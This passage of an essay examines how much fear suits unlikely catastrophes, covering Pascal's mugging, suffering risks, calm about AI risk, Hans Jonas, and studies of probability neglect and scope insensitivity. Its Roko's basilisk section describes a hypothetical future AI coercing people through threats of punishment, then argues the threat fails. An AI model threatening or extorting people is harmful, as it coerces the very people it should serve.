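Such a cut-off makes more sense as a rule for personal fear than for public policy. If each of 8 billion people has a separate one in two million chance of dying from a pollutant, each of them may ignore it, but about 4,000 people will die. D'Arms and Jacobson's phrase "sufficiently likely", read literally, would set a cut-off for fear.

A third response is that opposite possibilities cancel out. The stranger might reward Pascal for paying, but someone else might reward him for refusing. Pascal has no reason to think either more likely, so he can ignore both and keep his $100.

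However, the two chances cancel only if they are almost equal. If they are 1 in a trillion and 0.9 in a trillion, the difference is 0.1 in a trillion, and a large enough promise makes even that worth more than $100. Cancellation also matters more for action than for fear. If a terrible outcome is equally likely whatever a person does, she has no reason to prefer one action to another, but she is in just as much danger, and anxiety may still be fitting, as it was in Fritz's surgery case.

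Each response has a serious drawback when we weigh everyone's interests impartially. The drawbacks are much smaller for someone deciding how much to fear for herself, so she can more easily accept a limit on how bad an outcome can be, or ignore probabilities below some cut-off.

### Are suffering risks too unlikely to matter?

The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that suffering risks differ from the mugger's promise. It grants that each way such suffering could arise may be very improbable, but thinks their combined probability is too high to ignore.

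One of its arguments is that things could go wrong in many separate ways. If we proved that digital minds are impossible, we would learn little about the risks of industrial animal farming or permanent dictatorship. With ten independent pathways, each with a one in a thousand chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.999<sup>10</sup>, or about 1%.

With ten pathways at one in a billion each, however, the total probability would be only one in 100 million. The total for ten pathways can be at most ten times the probability of the likeliest one. So the total is negligible unless there are a great many pathways or at least one is fairly likely. The pathways may also depend on a shared condition. If all of them required humanity to spread beyond Earth, and that had a 5% chance, the total could not exceed 5%.

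The center also argues that the causes of such suffering are familiar, since tyranny, factory farming and nature have already produced suffering on a large scale. This is its best argument, because it rests on real cases, whereas Pascal has only the mugger's word.

Familiar causes of suffering won't necessarily produce it on an unprecedented scale, though, and people have also abolished slavery and passed laws against cruelty to animals. We know from past suffering that the causes are real, but not how often they would overcome efforts to restrain them.

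The center believes technology could make things worse by enlarging familiar harms and by creating ones nobody has thought of. It accepts that new technology also helps to solve problems. Unknown inventions might cause suffering or prevent it, so on their own they are weak evidence either way.

Its remaining argument is about population size. If there were a million times as many sentient beings as today, a disaster that affected one in a thousand of them would harm a thousand times as many as are now alive. A larger population therefore makes it easier for a future event to count as a suffering risk. But the disaster would not affect 99.9% of that population, so the outcome needn't be the wholly terrible future that the phrase "suffering risk" may suggest.

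*We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* gives a reason for caution about all arguments of this kind, since people may keep worrying about a danger only because the evidence is too thin to rule it out. It contrasts climate science, which has precise concepts such as temperature and sea level, with the case for existential risk from misaligned AI, which relies on abstract arguments, ambiguous concepts and rough analogies. The case for suffering risks is at least as abstract.

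The center doesn't claim to know the probability, but it concludes that treating suffering risks as negligible would be unreasonable. Its arguments support giving these risks some attention. No one has shown that the chance is below one in a billion, and the causes are real enough that anyone confident of this would need a good argument. But "not negligible" could mean anything from one in a million to one in ten. The center asks for research, better institutions and a "proportional" share of moral concern, all of which a government could grant without anyone being afraid, and it says that these risks needn't eclipse every other concern.

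If immense suffering did occur, most of it would happen to others, such as farmed animals or digital minds in a much larger future population. A tiny chance of it therefore gives readers a reason to care about those beings, but very little reason to fear for themselves.

### Roko's basilisk

Roko's basilisk is different because it seems to threaten the person who hears about it. Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* recounts that in July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko claimed that a powerful and well-meaning future AI might punish people who had known about existential risks but hadn't given all their disposable income to reducing them. He thought it would particularly target people who had considered this argument, hence the name, which comes from a legendary reptile that kills with a glance.

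Other users largely rejected the argument. The simplest objection is that once the AI exists, punishing people for past behaviour would use up resources and gain it nothing, because they have already given or kept their money and punishment can't change that.

Roko had tried to get around this objection with an idea from decision theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does. But if the players are exact copies who always choose alike, the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each. Cooperating then looks better, even though neither player's choice causes the other's.

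Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, had proposed a decision theory under which such players would cooperate. Roko extended the idea to a person today and an AI in the future. He argued that if the person could predict the AI accurately enough, its threat could influence her before the AI existed. People call this "acausal" extortion because the threat is supposed to work without the AI causing anything in her time.

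The extension fails for several reasons. The copies in the game can rely on each other because they are identical, but nobody today knows a future AI's reasoning in nearly that much detail. In 2014, Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could tell, no one on Earth had the knowledge needed to be blackmailed this way, even if they tried. An AI that wanted to frighten people would also do best if they believed its threat and it then didn't carry it out. It would have no reason to threaten a person who ignores all such threats.

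Cancellation helps here too, because many AIs with opposed aims might one day exist, and one might punish exactly the behaviour that another rewards. The chances needn't balance perfectly, as worried people sometimes reply, but this only somewhat weakens the cancellation argument and doesn't answer the objection that the threat doesn't work in the first place. *Acausal normalcy*, by a researcher who has proved theorems about when acausal trade is feasible, similarly concludes that no powerful hazard from knowing about the subject survives careful reasoning.

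Yudkowsky nevertheless deleted Roko's post and banned the topic for several years. Outsiders took the ban as a sign that LessWrong's users believed the argument. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* disputes both that inference and the common story that Roko wanted to scare people into donating; he was arguing that nobody should build such an AI. Yudkowsky later said that he had thought the scenario obviously wrong, and was angry that Roko had published an idea Roko himself believed would harm readers. People who heard of the ban but not this explanation could easily have concluded that the danger was real.

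### The distress, and what to do about it

The idea badly frightened some people. Roko wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute, an AI research organisation linked to Yudkowsky, had suffered terrible nightmares about it. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, which is hostile to LessWrong, quotes Yudkowsky's deletion notice, in which he wrote that the post had psychologically damaged at least some readers. These second-hand reports about a few unnamed people show that the idea could cause distress, but not how often it did.

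Roko was unhappy too. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* quotes him wishing that he had never learned about any of these ideas, and putting the probability of harm at around one in 500. That is 200 million billion times the one in 10<sup>20</sup> chance in the LessWrong exchange, and twice the chance of losing Fritz's lottery with a thousand slips. At one in 500, it would be fitting to feel considerable anxiety about a terrible personal penalty, so the best way to criticise this fear is to show that the threat doesn't work.

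Yet explaining this often doesn't help. Raemon (2023) reports in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* that about once a month, LessWrong's moderators hear from a new user worried about the basilisk or something similar. Other users used to explain why the threat doesn't work, and the newcomer would then ask about some special case they hadn't covered. Raemon suspects that many of these people are caught in a loop in which more worrying leads to more anxiety, and that no amount of explanation will satisfy them.

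Raemon recommends rereading a few accounts of why the danger isn't real, until the reasons no longer seem a complete mystery. If doubts keep coming after that, he attributes them to anxiety rather than a gap in the person's understanding of decision theory. He then suggests finding something else to think about, getting some fresh air, or talking to friends or a therapist. Raemon admits that he doesn't know what works best, and his advice is based on conversations rather than trials of ways to ease lasting fear.

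He also offers a short argument for dropping the subject. Either thinking about acausal threats is dangerous, in which case it is better not to, or it isn't, in which case worrying about them is mostly a waste of time. This works for the basilisk because, on Roko's own account, thinking about the threat exposes a person to it, and no further thought would protect her. It would be a bad argument about a lump on the neck, because thinking about the lump may lead a person to see a doctor.

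### Did a vivid story make the danger feel likelier?

Nobody seems to have measured how likely the basilisk felt to the people it frightened. According to RationalWiki, some of them suffered serious distress even though they were fairly sure the idea was silly. Perhaps the story made the punishment feel likely even though they judged it unlikely. Or perhaps it never felt likely, and the thought of something so bad was frightening enough by itself, as experiments on probability neglect would suggest.

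Third, fear may have affected the reasoning. In *Is acausal extortion possible?*, someone replying to a worried user suggests first checking whether the user's feelings have made the frightening interpretations stand out or his arguments less rigorous. A frightened person may look hard for flaws in every reassurance but hardly at all for flaws in the threat, and so end up with a higher estimate than her evidence supports.

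Adding details to a story makes it easier to picture but less probable, because each detail is one more thing that has to be true. For the basilisk to harm someone, people would have to build a suitable AI. The AI would have to learn what she had known and done, gain some influence over her through her thoughts about its threat, commit itself to the threat, and carry it out. For the total probability to reach Roko's one in 500, each of these five steps would need a chance of about 29%, given the steps before it. At 10% each, the total would be one in 100,000, and the objections to the basilisk suggest that some steps are much less likely than 10%.

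Suffering risks as a category are more likely than any particular scenario, because only one of many pathways has to happen. A person can therefore think the category deserves serious attention and still regard the scenario that frightens her as extremely unlikely.

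## Does staying calm show a lack of belief or concern?

Some people who take existential risks seriously worry that they aren't frightened enough. One LessWrong commenter was concerned about not "freaking out enough" about AI, and wondered whether someone with no strong emotional response was only pretending to herself that the danger was real. As a test, the commenter tried picturing the catastrophe, or some symbol of it, and felt a calm sadness rather than panic. The commenter concluded that the danger hadn't set off a fight-or-flight response, and shouldn't have, because it wouldn't arrive within minutes.

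Staying calm about a risk can look like disbelief or a lack of concern. A man who says that a bridge is about to collapse, but calmly drives over it every morning, probably doesn't believe what he says. If another man believes it but feels nothing because only strangers use the bridge, he may not care enough about them.

### Missing moods

The economist Bryan Caplan (2016), in *The missing moods*, argued that we can partly judge how reliable a view's supporters are by comparing their mood with the mood a reasonable supporter would have. Modern wars almost always kill many innocent people, so someone with good reasons for supporting a war would feel sorrow and keep hoping for a peaceful way out. The supporters Caplan knew were angry or swaggering, and some laughed when he mentioned civilian deaths. He thought this was a strong reason to doubt them, though not proof that they were wrong.

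Luke Muehlhauser (2021), in *Musk's non-missing mood*, applied the idea to AI. He and his colleagues had spoken to many machine learning researchers who put the chance that AI would destroy civilisation within a few decades at 5%, 15% or even 40%. Many didn't seem very upset, and didn't seem to be doing anything about it. He contrasted them with Elon Musk. When an interviewer raised the subject, Musk looked dejected and described years of failing to persuade politicians to regulate AI. Muehlhauser disagreed with Musk about plenty of things, but believed that Musk felt the danger "in his bones" and was spending much of his time and money on it.

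Readers of Caplan's post on Econlib objected that the moods people show in public are often tactical. A supporter of war might hide his sympathy for civilians so that the enemy can't exploit it. Another reader doubted that any set of facts makes only one mood reasonable. He pointed out that Caplan himself rarely sounds anguished when he writes about immigration, although he believes that closed borders keep billions of people poor. If Caplan's belief is sincere despite his cheerful tone, a researcher who calmly discusses a 15% chance of catastrophe over lunch can be sincere too.

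People also get used to bad news. A reader of Muehlhauser's post suggested that people have a fairly stable level of anxiety, which even a death sentence raises for only a few weeks or months. This could explain why someone who reached her estimate years ago is calm. It doesn't work as well for some of the researchers Muehlhauser had in mind, who gave their figures only after some discussion and argument. Someone who arrives at 15% during a conversation may not yet have taken in what that figure means.

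### When gut feeling lags behind the estimate

In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that he first heard about AI risk in 2013 and came to find the argument strong enough to take seriously, though it didn't feel real. He could picture a nuclear war or a pandemic, but he had almost no picture of an AI catastrophe. At the time, he treated his lack of visceral worry as a reason to doubt the argument, because a gut reaction sometimes reflects a problem that explicit reasoning has missed. He now gives that reason less weight.

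Carlsmith changed his mind partly because gut reactions depend so much on how easily we can picture something. Everyone knows that they will die, yet many people take it in only when a doctor shows them the scans. Katja Grace, a researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, compares calling AI risk abstract to calling the Second World War abstract in 1935. Carlsmith noticed a similar delay in his own reactions to AI progress. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but was still shaken when he first used one that had.

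This lag can distort a person's probabilities. She may reasonably think her estimate will probably rise, as long as a smaller chance of a larger fall balances the likely rise. But if she expects it to rise *on average*, she is being inconsistent and should raise it now.

In one of Carlsmith's examples, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, an AI model that did not yet exist, will be "scary smart". She would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Her estimate before the model appears should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But the model is far off and she feels no alarm, so when someone asks her, she says 10%.

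Suppose the model then turns out to be as capable as she expected. A rise from 42% to 50% would be reasonable, since she has ruled out the one-in-five chance that it would be less impressive. A jump from 10% to 50% would mean her first answer was too low, because she had ignored things she already believed. Carlsmith thinks he made a similar mistake in 2021, when he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. He more than doubled it soon afterwards.

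He also says that nobody should think there is more than a one in *x* chance that her estimate will ever grow *x* times larger. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% should be at least 90% confident that her estimate will never reach 10%. The limit applies to pessimists too. Someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe gives a 0.01% chance that things will go well, and she should think it at most 1% likely that her estimate of that chance will ever rise to 1%.

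A later rise in dread doesn't always mean that someone was wrong earlier. Someone with a phobia of flying can predict that a crash will seem much more likely once she is on board, but she shouldn't raise her estimate today for that reason. Her dread may also grow while her estimate stays the same. Carlsmith nevertheless tends to trust his future reactions to AI, because by then he will have seen more of it. He would give the same weight to finding a highly capable system less frightening than he had expected.

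A calm person's estimate of the risk may be too low, but she can check it without trying to frighten herself. She can ask what she would think if the next few AI models did everything she expects of them, and adjust her estimate now. Carlsmith cautions that imagining a catastrophe vividly isn't always productive, and he treats staying motivated and well as a separate skill.

### A duty to be afraid

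A person could estimate the risks correctly and still seem to fail future generations by feeling nothing for them. The philosopher Hans Jonas wrote in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979) that people ought to fear for those generations. He was thinking mainly of the slow exhaustion and pollution of the planet, which he considered a greater threat than nuclear weapons.

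In *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, Magnus Ferguson (2025) reconstructs Jonas's argument. Modern technology lets us harm people who will live long after us, so we have duties to them. But Jonas believed that people act on a duty only if they feel its force, and our feelings respond to those we love or live alongside, not to people who don't exist yet. We therefore have to produce the feeling ourselves, "by an effort of reason and imagination". Jonas chose fear because he thought people recognise evils more readily than goods and disagree about them less.

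According to Ferguson, "you ought to be afraid" usually means that fear would fit the danger, that it would be useful, or that a person of good character would feel it. Jonas seems to have believed all three. But Ferguson argues that even together they don't amount to Jonas's demand that people bring about this fear. He finds the same demand in climate activist Greta Thunberg's 2019 speech at Davos, where she told her audience that she wanted them to panic.

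One objection to a duty to feel fear is that people can't feel it at will, and no one can have a duty to do what she can't do. Ferguson replies that fear, on Aristotle's account, is a kind of pain that comes from imagining a future harm, and we have some control over what we imagine. A driver approaching a junction where she once nearly crashed can deliberately recall the near miss and drive more carefully as a result. Ferguson therefore takes Jonas to be asking us to imagine future harms in a way that invites fear, and thinks this exercise can stand in for the fear even if we don't fully feel it.

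On this reading, the LessWrong commenter had made the kind of effort Jonas asks for, and feeling calm sadness afterwards was no failure.

Jonas's demand is less clearly a separate kind of "ought". If the exercise is meant to make us notice future people and act on their behalf, the demand looks like a duty to do something useful. Ferguson also says that when others tell us we ought to be afraid, we have some reason to re-examine our feelings by the usual standards. That seems right, but a person can re-examine her calm and find nothing wrong with it.

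Jonas's fear is also quite different from terror. He called it a "spiritual sort of fear". We feel it mainly on behalf of other people, we have to cultivate it deliberately, and it is meant to make us act more cautiously. Terror usually comes without our choosing it and makes careful thought very difficult. Jonas comes closer to terror in one passage, where he asks people to fear a distant evil as if it threatened them or those near to them now. Read literally, this means we should feel about the next century as the pedestrian feels about the skidding car. But he also called fear a useful "first word", not the last, which suggests that it should start us thinking and then give way to other considerations.

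Ferguson himself has several objections to Jonas. Jonas says little about how to keep fear from turning into despair, exhaustion or denial. He doesn't say who should be afraid or how much, so he seems to ask the same of a child as of a head of government. Critics have also worried that governments could use his ideas to justify authoritarian rule. For a calm person, the most important objection is that reasoned argument might be enough to move her. Whether fear makes people act is an empirical question, but if she already does what she can for future generations because she is convinced she should, she is doing what Jonas wanted fear to make her do.

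### Is feeling a sign of concern or part of it?

Suppose a doctor spends thirty years preparing hospitals for pandemics and never feels afraid of one. Her colleague does the same work and often lies awake worrying about one. Does the colleague care more?

In *Virtuous and Vicious Anger*, Nicolas Bommarito (2017) treats anger as a sign of what a person cares about, so it can be virtuous when it comes from moral concern. He rejects both the view that a virtuous person must feel some anger and the view that anger is incompatible with virtue. A person can have the concern without the anger, just as someone can have an infection without a fever. If the same is true of fear, the doctor may care as much as her colleague does, and her thirty years of work are good evidence that she cares a great deal.

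Charlie Kurth (2018), in *The Anxious Mind*, thinks anxiety matters to being a good person and making good decisions. In his view, feeling uneasy is part of being properly concerned, not merely a symptom of it. For example, when Martin Luther King was deciding whether to protest against the Vietnam War, his unease about a difficult moral question seems to have made him think harder about it. We may admire him for feeling that unease as well as for what he decided. Someone who made the same decision as casually as choosing a restaurant would seem to have missed something.

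But King still had a decision to make, while the doctor may have decided long ago what to do. Fritz notes that, on Kurth's account, anxiety is fitting only if a person has reason to assess the threat further and take steps to reduce her exposure to it. On an evening when the doctor has nothing more to find out or change, anxiety would not be fitting by that standard.

Fritz suspects that this condition is mistaken, because anxiety can seem fitting even when the possible outcome doesn't affect what to do. If he is also right that fit requires anxiety, the doctor's calm doesn't match the danger, but it wouldn't follow that she doesn't care.

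### Fearlessness

Most philosophers who write about virtue today think fear of a real danger is appropriate, and admire people who overcome it when they need to. In *Be Not Afraid*, Tyler Paytas (2021) sides instead with the ancient Stoics, who thought we are better off without fear, and ranks fearlessness above courage. A courageous person has to overcome an urge to avoid danger, while a fearless person has no such urge, so her feelings and values agree. Paytas thinks this harmony is valuable in itself and makes her more likely to do what she believes is right.

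Paytas allows that a fearless person's heart may race. In one of his examples, two boxers wait in their locker rooms before a title fight with pounding hearts. The challenger wouldn't want to be anywhere else, while the champion considers faking an injury to get out of it. Paytas counts only the champion as afraid. He defines fear as bodily arousal in response to an apparent danger, together with a wish to avoid it that wouldn't disappear at once if the person judged that she ought to face it. By this definition, a surfer who wants to swim away from a shark isn't afraid if that wish would vanish as soon as she saw that she had to rescue a child.

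Someone can therefore look calm and still be afraid. A man may seem relaxed about AI only because he changes the subject whenever it comes up. Paytas would count him as afraid if his heart races when he hears AI mentioned and he would still want to avoid the subject after deciding that he ought to learn more. Paytas would not count a woman as afraid if her heart races as she reads news about AI but she has no wish to look away.

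Paytas limits his discussion to people who face threats to themselves. His argument may support being fearless about one's own death in a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that we should feel nothing for other victims. We may admire a firefighter who has no fear for herself, but think less of her if she is indifferent to the family inside the house. This limit matters especially for suffering risks, because most of the victims would be others.

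### Does a person have to have suffered?

Someone who has never been in severe pain may be calm about suffering risks because she doesn't know how bad suffering can be. Brian Tomasik considers this possibility on his website, Reducing Suffering, and says that many of the people he knows who work to reduce suffering have suffered severely themselves. He also cites Greenberg and colleagues (2018), who found that adults who reported a traumatic event in childhood were more empathetic on average than those who didn't.

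This is weak evidence that a person must have suffered to care. Tomasik has no exact statistics about his acquaintances, and a correlation doesn't show that trauma caused the empathy. He also knows many people in Switzerland and Berlin who work on reducing suffering largely for theoretical reasons, without having been through anything similar or feeling strong emotions about it.

His own history is mixed evidence. At 15 he developed an illness that made eating painful for months and troubled him for several years. He has been almost free of pain since about 2008, and says his empathy has hardly faded. But he suspects that he would be less focused on suffering if he had never been ill. So his illness may have helped start his concern, though the concern has lasted through years with almost no pain.

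Distress can even make people less able to help others. Tomasik says that when he feels unwell he can't think about helping others, and that he is often most productive when he is enjoying himself. But he also finds that comfort lets his mind wander to things that matter less. Comfortable people may need reminders that others are suffering, but they can help without suffering themselves.

### How much can we infer from calm?

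A person's mood can be weak evidence of whether they are concerned, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a researcher says there is a 15% chance of an AI catastrophe, and we think there is a 50% chance that she is sincerely concerned. Suppose also that 70% of sincerely concerned people would seem calm in conversation, because of their temperament, because they have got used to the idea or because they hide their feelings, and that 90% of other people would seem calm. If she seems calm, the chance that she is sincerely concerned falls from 50% to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9), or about 44%.

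Suppose we learn instead that she has done nothing about the danger, although she easily could have. If 20% of sincerely concerned people and 90% of the others would do nothing, the chance that she is sincere falls to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. These figures are invented, but inaction is stronger evidence than calm if concerned people are often calm and rarely do nothing.

The researchers Muehlhauser described were therefore easier to criticize for doing nothing than for seeming cheerful. Many people can't do much about AI, so their inaction may show only that they see nothing useful to do. A machine learning researcher has less excuse, because she could work on making AI safer or stop helping to make it more powerful.

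Calm is more revealing in someone who isn't usually calm. If someone panics over a delayed train but feels nothing about her own estimate of a 15% chance that everyone will die, an even temper can't explain her calm. She may not believe the estimate, or she may believe it but find extinction much harder to picture than a missed connection, as Carlsmith did for years while working on the problem.

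## Does human fear respond to probability and scale?

Fear responds strongly to how easily we can picture a danger and how close it seems, but much less to how probable it is and how many people it threatens. Probability and scale are what make the expected badness of existential risks so large, yet a person can panic over a delayed train and feel nothing about a 15% chance that everyone will die.

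### Feeling and calculation

In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recalls taking a flight about a week after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. He believed the danger was very small, but he had a miserable night beforehand.

In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues offered a general explanation for cases like this. Most theories of choice assumed that people estimate how bad and how likely each outcome is, then combine the two. Loewenstein and colleagues argued that people's feelings at the moment of choosing also matter. These feelings often diverge from people's own estimates of the risk, partly because feelings also depend on how vivid an outcome is and how soon it might happen. *Risk Perception and Affect* (2006) calls the quick, intuitive response "risk as feelings" and the deliberate one "risk as analysis".

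On this hypothesis, Sunstein's two reactions had different causes. He could easily picture a hijacking that week, but he couldn't picture a very low probability.

### Electric shocks and arsenic

*Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001) tested whether emotion makes people less sensitive to probability. Some participants imagined an experiment with a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and others imagined one with a chance of losing $20. Everyone said how much they would pay to avoid taking part.

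Sunstein reports that people would pay a median of $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. They would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. If payments were proportional to probability, $10 for a 99% chance of a shock would imply about 10 cents for a 1% chance, so the $7 people offered was roughly 70 times the proportional amount.

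Sunstein calls this tendency probability neglect. When an outcome arouses strong feelings, people respond to how bad it is and hardly at all to how likely it is. He tested this on about 100 law students at the University of Chicago, asking what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was one in a million for some students and one in 100,000 for others. Half of the students read a gruesome description of the cancer.

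Without the description, the median payment rose from $25 for the smaller risk to $100 for the larger one. With it, the median was $100 for both. But each group had only about 25 students, who had to choose from seven amounts, so a median could easily stay the same while many answers changed. The averages rose in both cases, from $71 to $194 without the description and from $133 to $241 with it. The vivid wording therefore seems to have weakened the students' response to probability without removing it.

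Payments are also an imperfect measure of fear. If a student would pay $100 to remove a one-in-a-million risk, a proportional payment to remove a risk ten times larger would be $1,000, which she might not be able to afford. A tight budget can't explain the answers about electric shocks, though, because those amounts were so small.

People respond weakly to differences between small probabilities even when nothing has frightened them. Sunstein describes a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which people would pay the same insurance premium, on average, whether the risk was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in 10 million. Each person saw only one of these figures, and most of us can't tell how small such a risk is without another to compare it with. Seeing two figures together helps, but not much. In another study, people would pay only 15% more to cut their risk of dying while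 travelling by 7 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although the first cut is 75% larger.

A reader may therefore feel much the same about a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe as about a one in 10 million chance. But people do respond to the difference between a small chance and none. Sunstein quotes John Weingart, who wrote that degrees of unlikeliness don't comfort someone prone to worry without proof that harm is impossible. Similarly, the LessWrong newcomers kept finding one more special case in which Roko's basilisk might still work.

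### Do the findings hold up?

FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to replicate Rottenstreich and Hsee's work and records it as a failure. The attempt repeated a different experiment from the same paper, in which people chose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. In the original, with 40 participants, 70% chose the kiss when they had only a 1% chance of getting their choice, and 35% did when they were certain to get it. In the replication, with more than 7,000 participants, 47% chose the kiss at a 1% chance and 51% at certainty, a slight difference in the opposite direction.

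This seriously weakens the general claim that emotion dulls our response to probability. It is weaker evidence about fear, because a kiss from a film star is a pleasant prospect and the atlas lists no attempt to repeat the shock experiment.

*The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) provides better evidence about unpleasant outcomes. In the study, 40 students first said how much they would pay to avoid various drug side effects. Suppose a student would pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid a fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. She might then have to choose between a drug with a 15% chance of causing fever and one with a 10% chance of causing insomnia. She would also face the same choice in money, between a 15% chance of losing 20 francs and a 10% chance of losing 25.

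By her own valuations, the expected losses are 3 francs for fever and 2.50 for insomnia, so she should risk insomnia. If she ignores the probabilities and avoids the worse outcome, she will risk fever. When the choices involved money, expected value best explained the decisions of 60% of the students, and the rule of avoiding the worse outcome best explained those of 5%. When the choices involved side effects, expected value best explained the decisions of 30%, and avoiding the worse outcome those of 45%. On average, students reversed their preference between the money and side-effect versions of a problem almost half the time.

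In a later experiment, 96 students had to click on boxes to see the outcomes and probabilities. For money, they looked at both about equally often. For side effects, they looked at outcomes about 4.5 times per problem and at probabilities 4.0 times, so they weren't ignoring the probabilities completely. Pachur and colleagues also found that a model in which people use probabilities but distort them explained the side-effect choices about as well as the rule that leaves them out.

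Those students only imagined the side effects. *Money does not stink* describes an experiment in which people gambled with real money and real unpleasant smells, and were less sensitive to probability with the smells. In an older experiment that Pachur and colleagues cite, people's hearts beat no faster while they waited for an electric shock that was certain than for one that had a 50% chance of happening. Heart rate is a more direct measure of fear than any choice or payment. Together, these results are good evidence that unpleasant prospects weaken our response to probability, though "neglect" is often too strong a word.

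### When people do track danger

People can respond to likelihood and severity together, as Notebaert, Masschelein and colleagues showed in *To risk or not to risk*. They recruited 37 students with low anxiety and 39 with high anxiety, and exposed them to the risk of a burst of noise through headphones. On each trial, the shade of one coloured rectangle showed how likely the burst was, from 20% to 100%, and the shade of another showed how loud it would be, from 60 to 100 decibels. A student could spend a virtual coin to cancel the burst, but would then have no coin for the next two trials, when a louder burst might come.

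Students were more likely to spend the coin when the noise was more probable or louder, though loudness influenced them more than probability did. Raising both together had an additional effect, which suggests that they were responding to something like probability multiplied by severity.

This additional effect was stronger in the anxious students. Notebaert and colleagues estimated it at 0.21 for a student whose anxiety was well above average and 0.09 for one whose anxiety was well below. Zero would mean that the two features affected choices only separately. Anxious students were less likely than calm ones to spend a coin when the total danger was small and more likely to spend one when it was greatest. The advantage was modest, and one estimate that adjusted for age and gender was narrowly consistent with no advantage. Still, the experiment is evidence against dismissing someone's judgment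 of a risk merely because she is an anxious person. The researchers caution that the advantage might disappear, or even reverse, in people with anxiety disorders.

The students did better than the people in the shock experiment, perhaps because their task was easier. The noise was only moderately unpleasant, the lowest likelihood was 20%, and each student faced more than 100 trials, with an immediate cost for wasting a coin. Their choices also tracked the danger more closely as the trials went on. Nobody can practise judging the risk of human extinction through repeated trials, and many of the disputed probabilities are far below 20%. The experiment also recorded the students' choices, not their fear, so they may have judged the danger well without their fear matching it.

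### Birds, refugees and large numbers

The best-known evidence about scale comes from a 1993 survey in which William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migratory birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. A hundredfold increase in birds raised the payment by only 10%.

Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. Daniel Kahneman suggested that people who read such a question picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil and answer according to how they feel about that bird. The picture is the same whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds are in danger.

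The economist Michael Hanemann objected that the survey also described the deaths as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the bird population. Someone who cares mainly about whether the population survives could reasonably regard all three losses as small. Another economist, Richard Carson, listed many surveys in which people offered to pay more for larger benefits. These objections make the bird survey weak evidence that people ignore numbers altogether, but they don't show that concern grows in proportion to them.

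Hsee and Rottenstreich later argued that feelings are part of the cause, because people who value something by how it makes them feel pay less attention to how much of it there is. FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* lists one replication, with a mixed result. As the theory predicts, monetary worth affected people's reactions less when they were receiving music books than when they were receiving cash, but the effect accounted for only about 1% of the variation in their answers.

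The psychologist Paul Slovic thinks that the first death moves us a great deal, each additional death moves us less, and very large numbers leave us numb. In a 1997 study he conducted with David Fetherstonhaugh and others, people valued an aid programme that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp more highly if the camp held 11,000 people than if it held 250,000. Those 4,500 lives were 41% of the smaller camp but less than 2% of the larger one.

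Slovic, Deborah Small and George Loewenstein also found that people gave more to a charity after reading about one hungry girl ($2.38 on average) than after reading statistics about millions of hungry people ($1.14). Maximilian Maier and colleagues later repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people and found that they gave no more after reading about the girl. The claim that one victim moves us more than many is therefore less certain than the claim that our concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims.

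### Soares's "On Caring"

In his 2014 essay "On Caring", AI safety researcher Nate Soares wrote that once numbers pass a thousand or so, they all just feel big to him. He imagines his feelings as a "care-o-meter" that works for about 150 people but can't register how much he cares about billions. He thinks everyone's feelings have this limit, so we should use multiplication to work out how much a problem matters and set our priorities by the result.

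Suppose a woman thinks cleaning one oiled bird is worth $3. If each bird matters as much as the first, cleaning 200,000 birds is worth $600,000, even though she feels hardly any more about them than about 2,000. She doesn't have $600,000, and she would need to compare the birds with everything else she could pay for. But by multiplying, she has learned that cleaning the larger number is worth 100 times as much, which she couldn't have learned from her feelings.

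Her calculation assumes that harms add up across individuals, which some people reject for birds and a few reject for human lives. It also needs reliable figures, but nobody has a defensible probability for suffering risks, so the result could be off by a factor of a million. Soares gives good reason not to rely on feelings to measure large numbers, but a calculation based on guesses may be no more reliable.

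If Soares is right, someone who cares about 8 billion people may feel much the same as someone who cares about a few hundred. This is another reason not to assume that someone without strong feelings doesn't care.

### How bad does extinction seem?

In the first study in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), 78% of 183 Americans said that human extinction would be bad. Asked how strongly they felt that it needs to be prevented, participants answered 6.0 out of 7 on average.

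The researchers then asked whether people think extinction is uniquely bad, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. Someone who chooses the last two thinks losing the last 20% is worse than losing the first 80%, presumably because humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe.

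Other participants saw one of four variations. In one, the catastrophe struck zebras instead of humans. In another, it left people unable to have children instead of killing them. A third reminded participants that humanity could have a long future if it survived, and the fourth told them this future would be long and better than today in every way. The samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students, who saw only two of the versions. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

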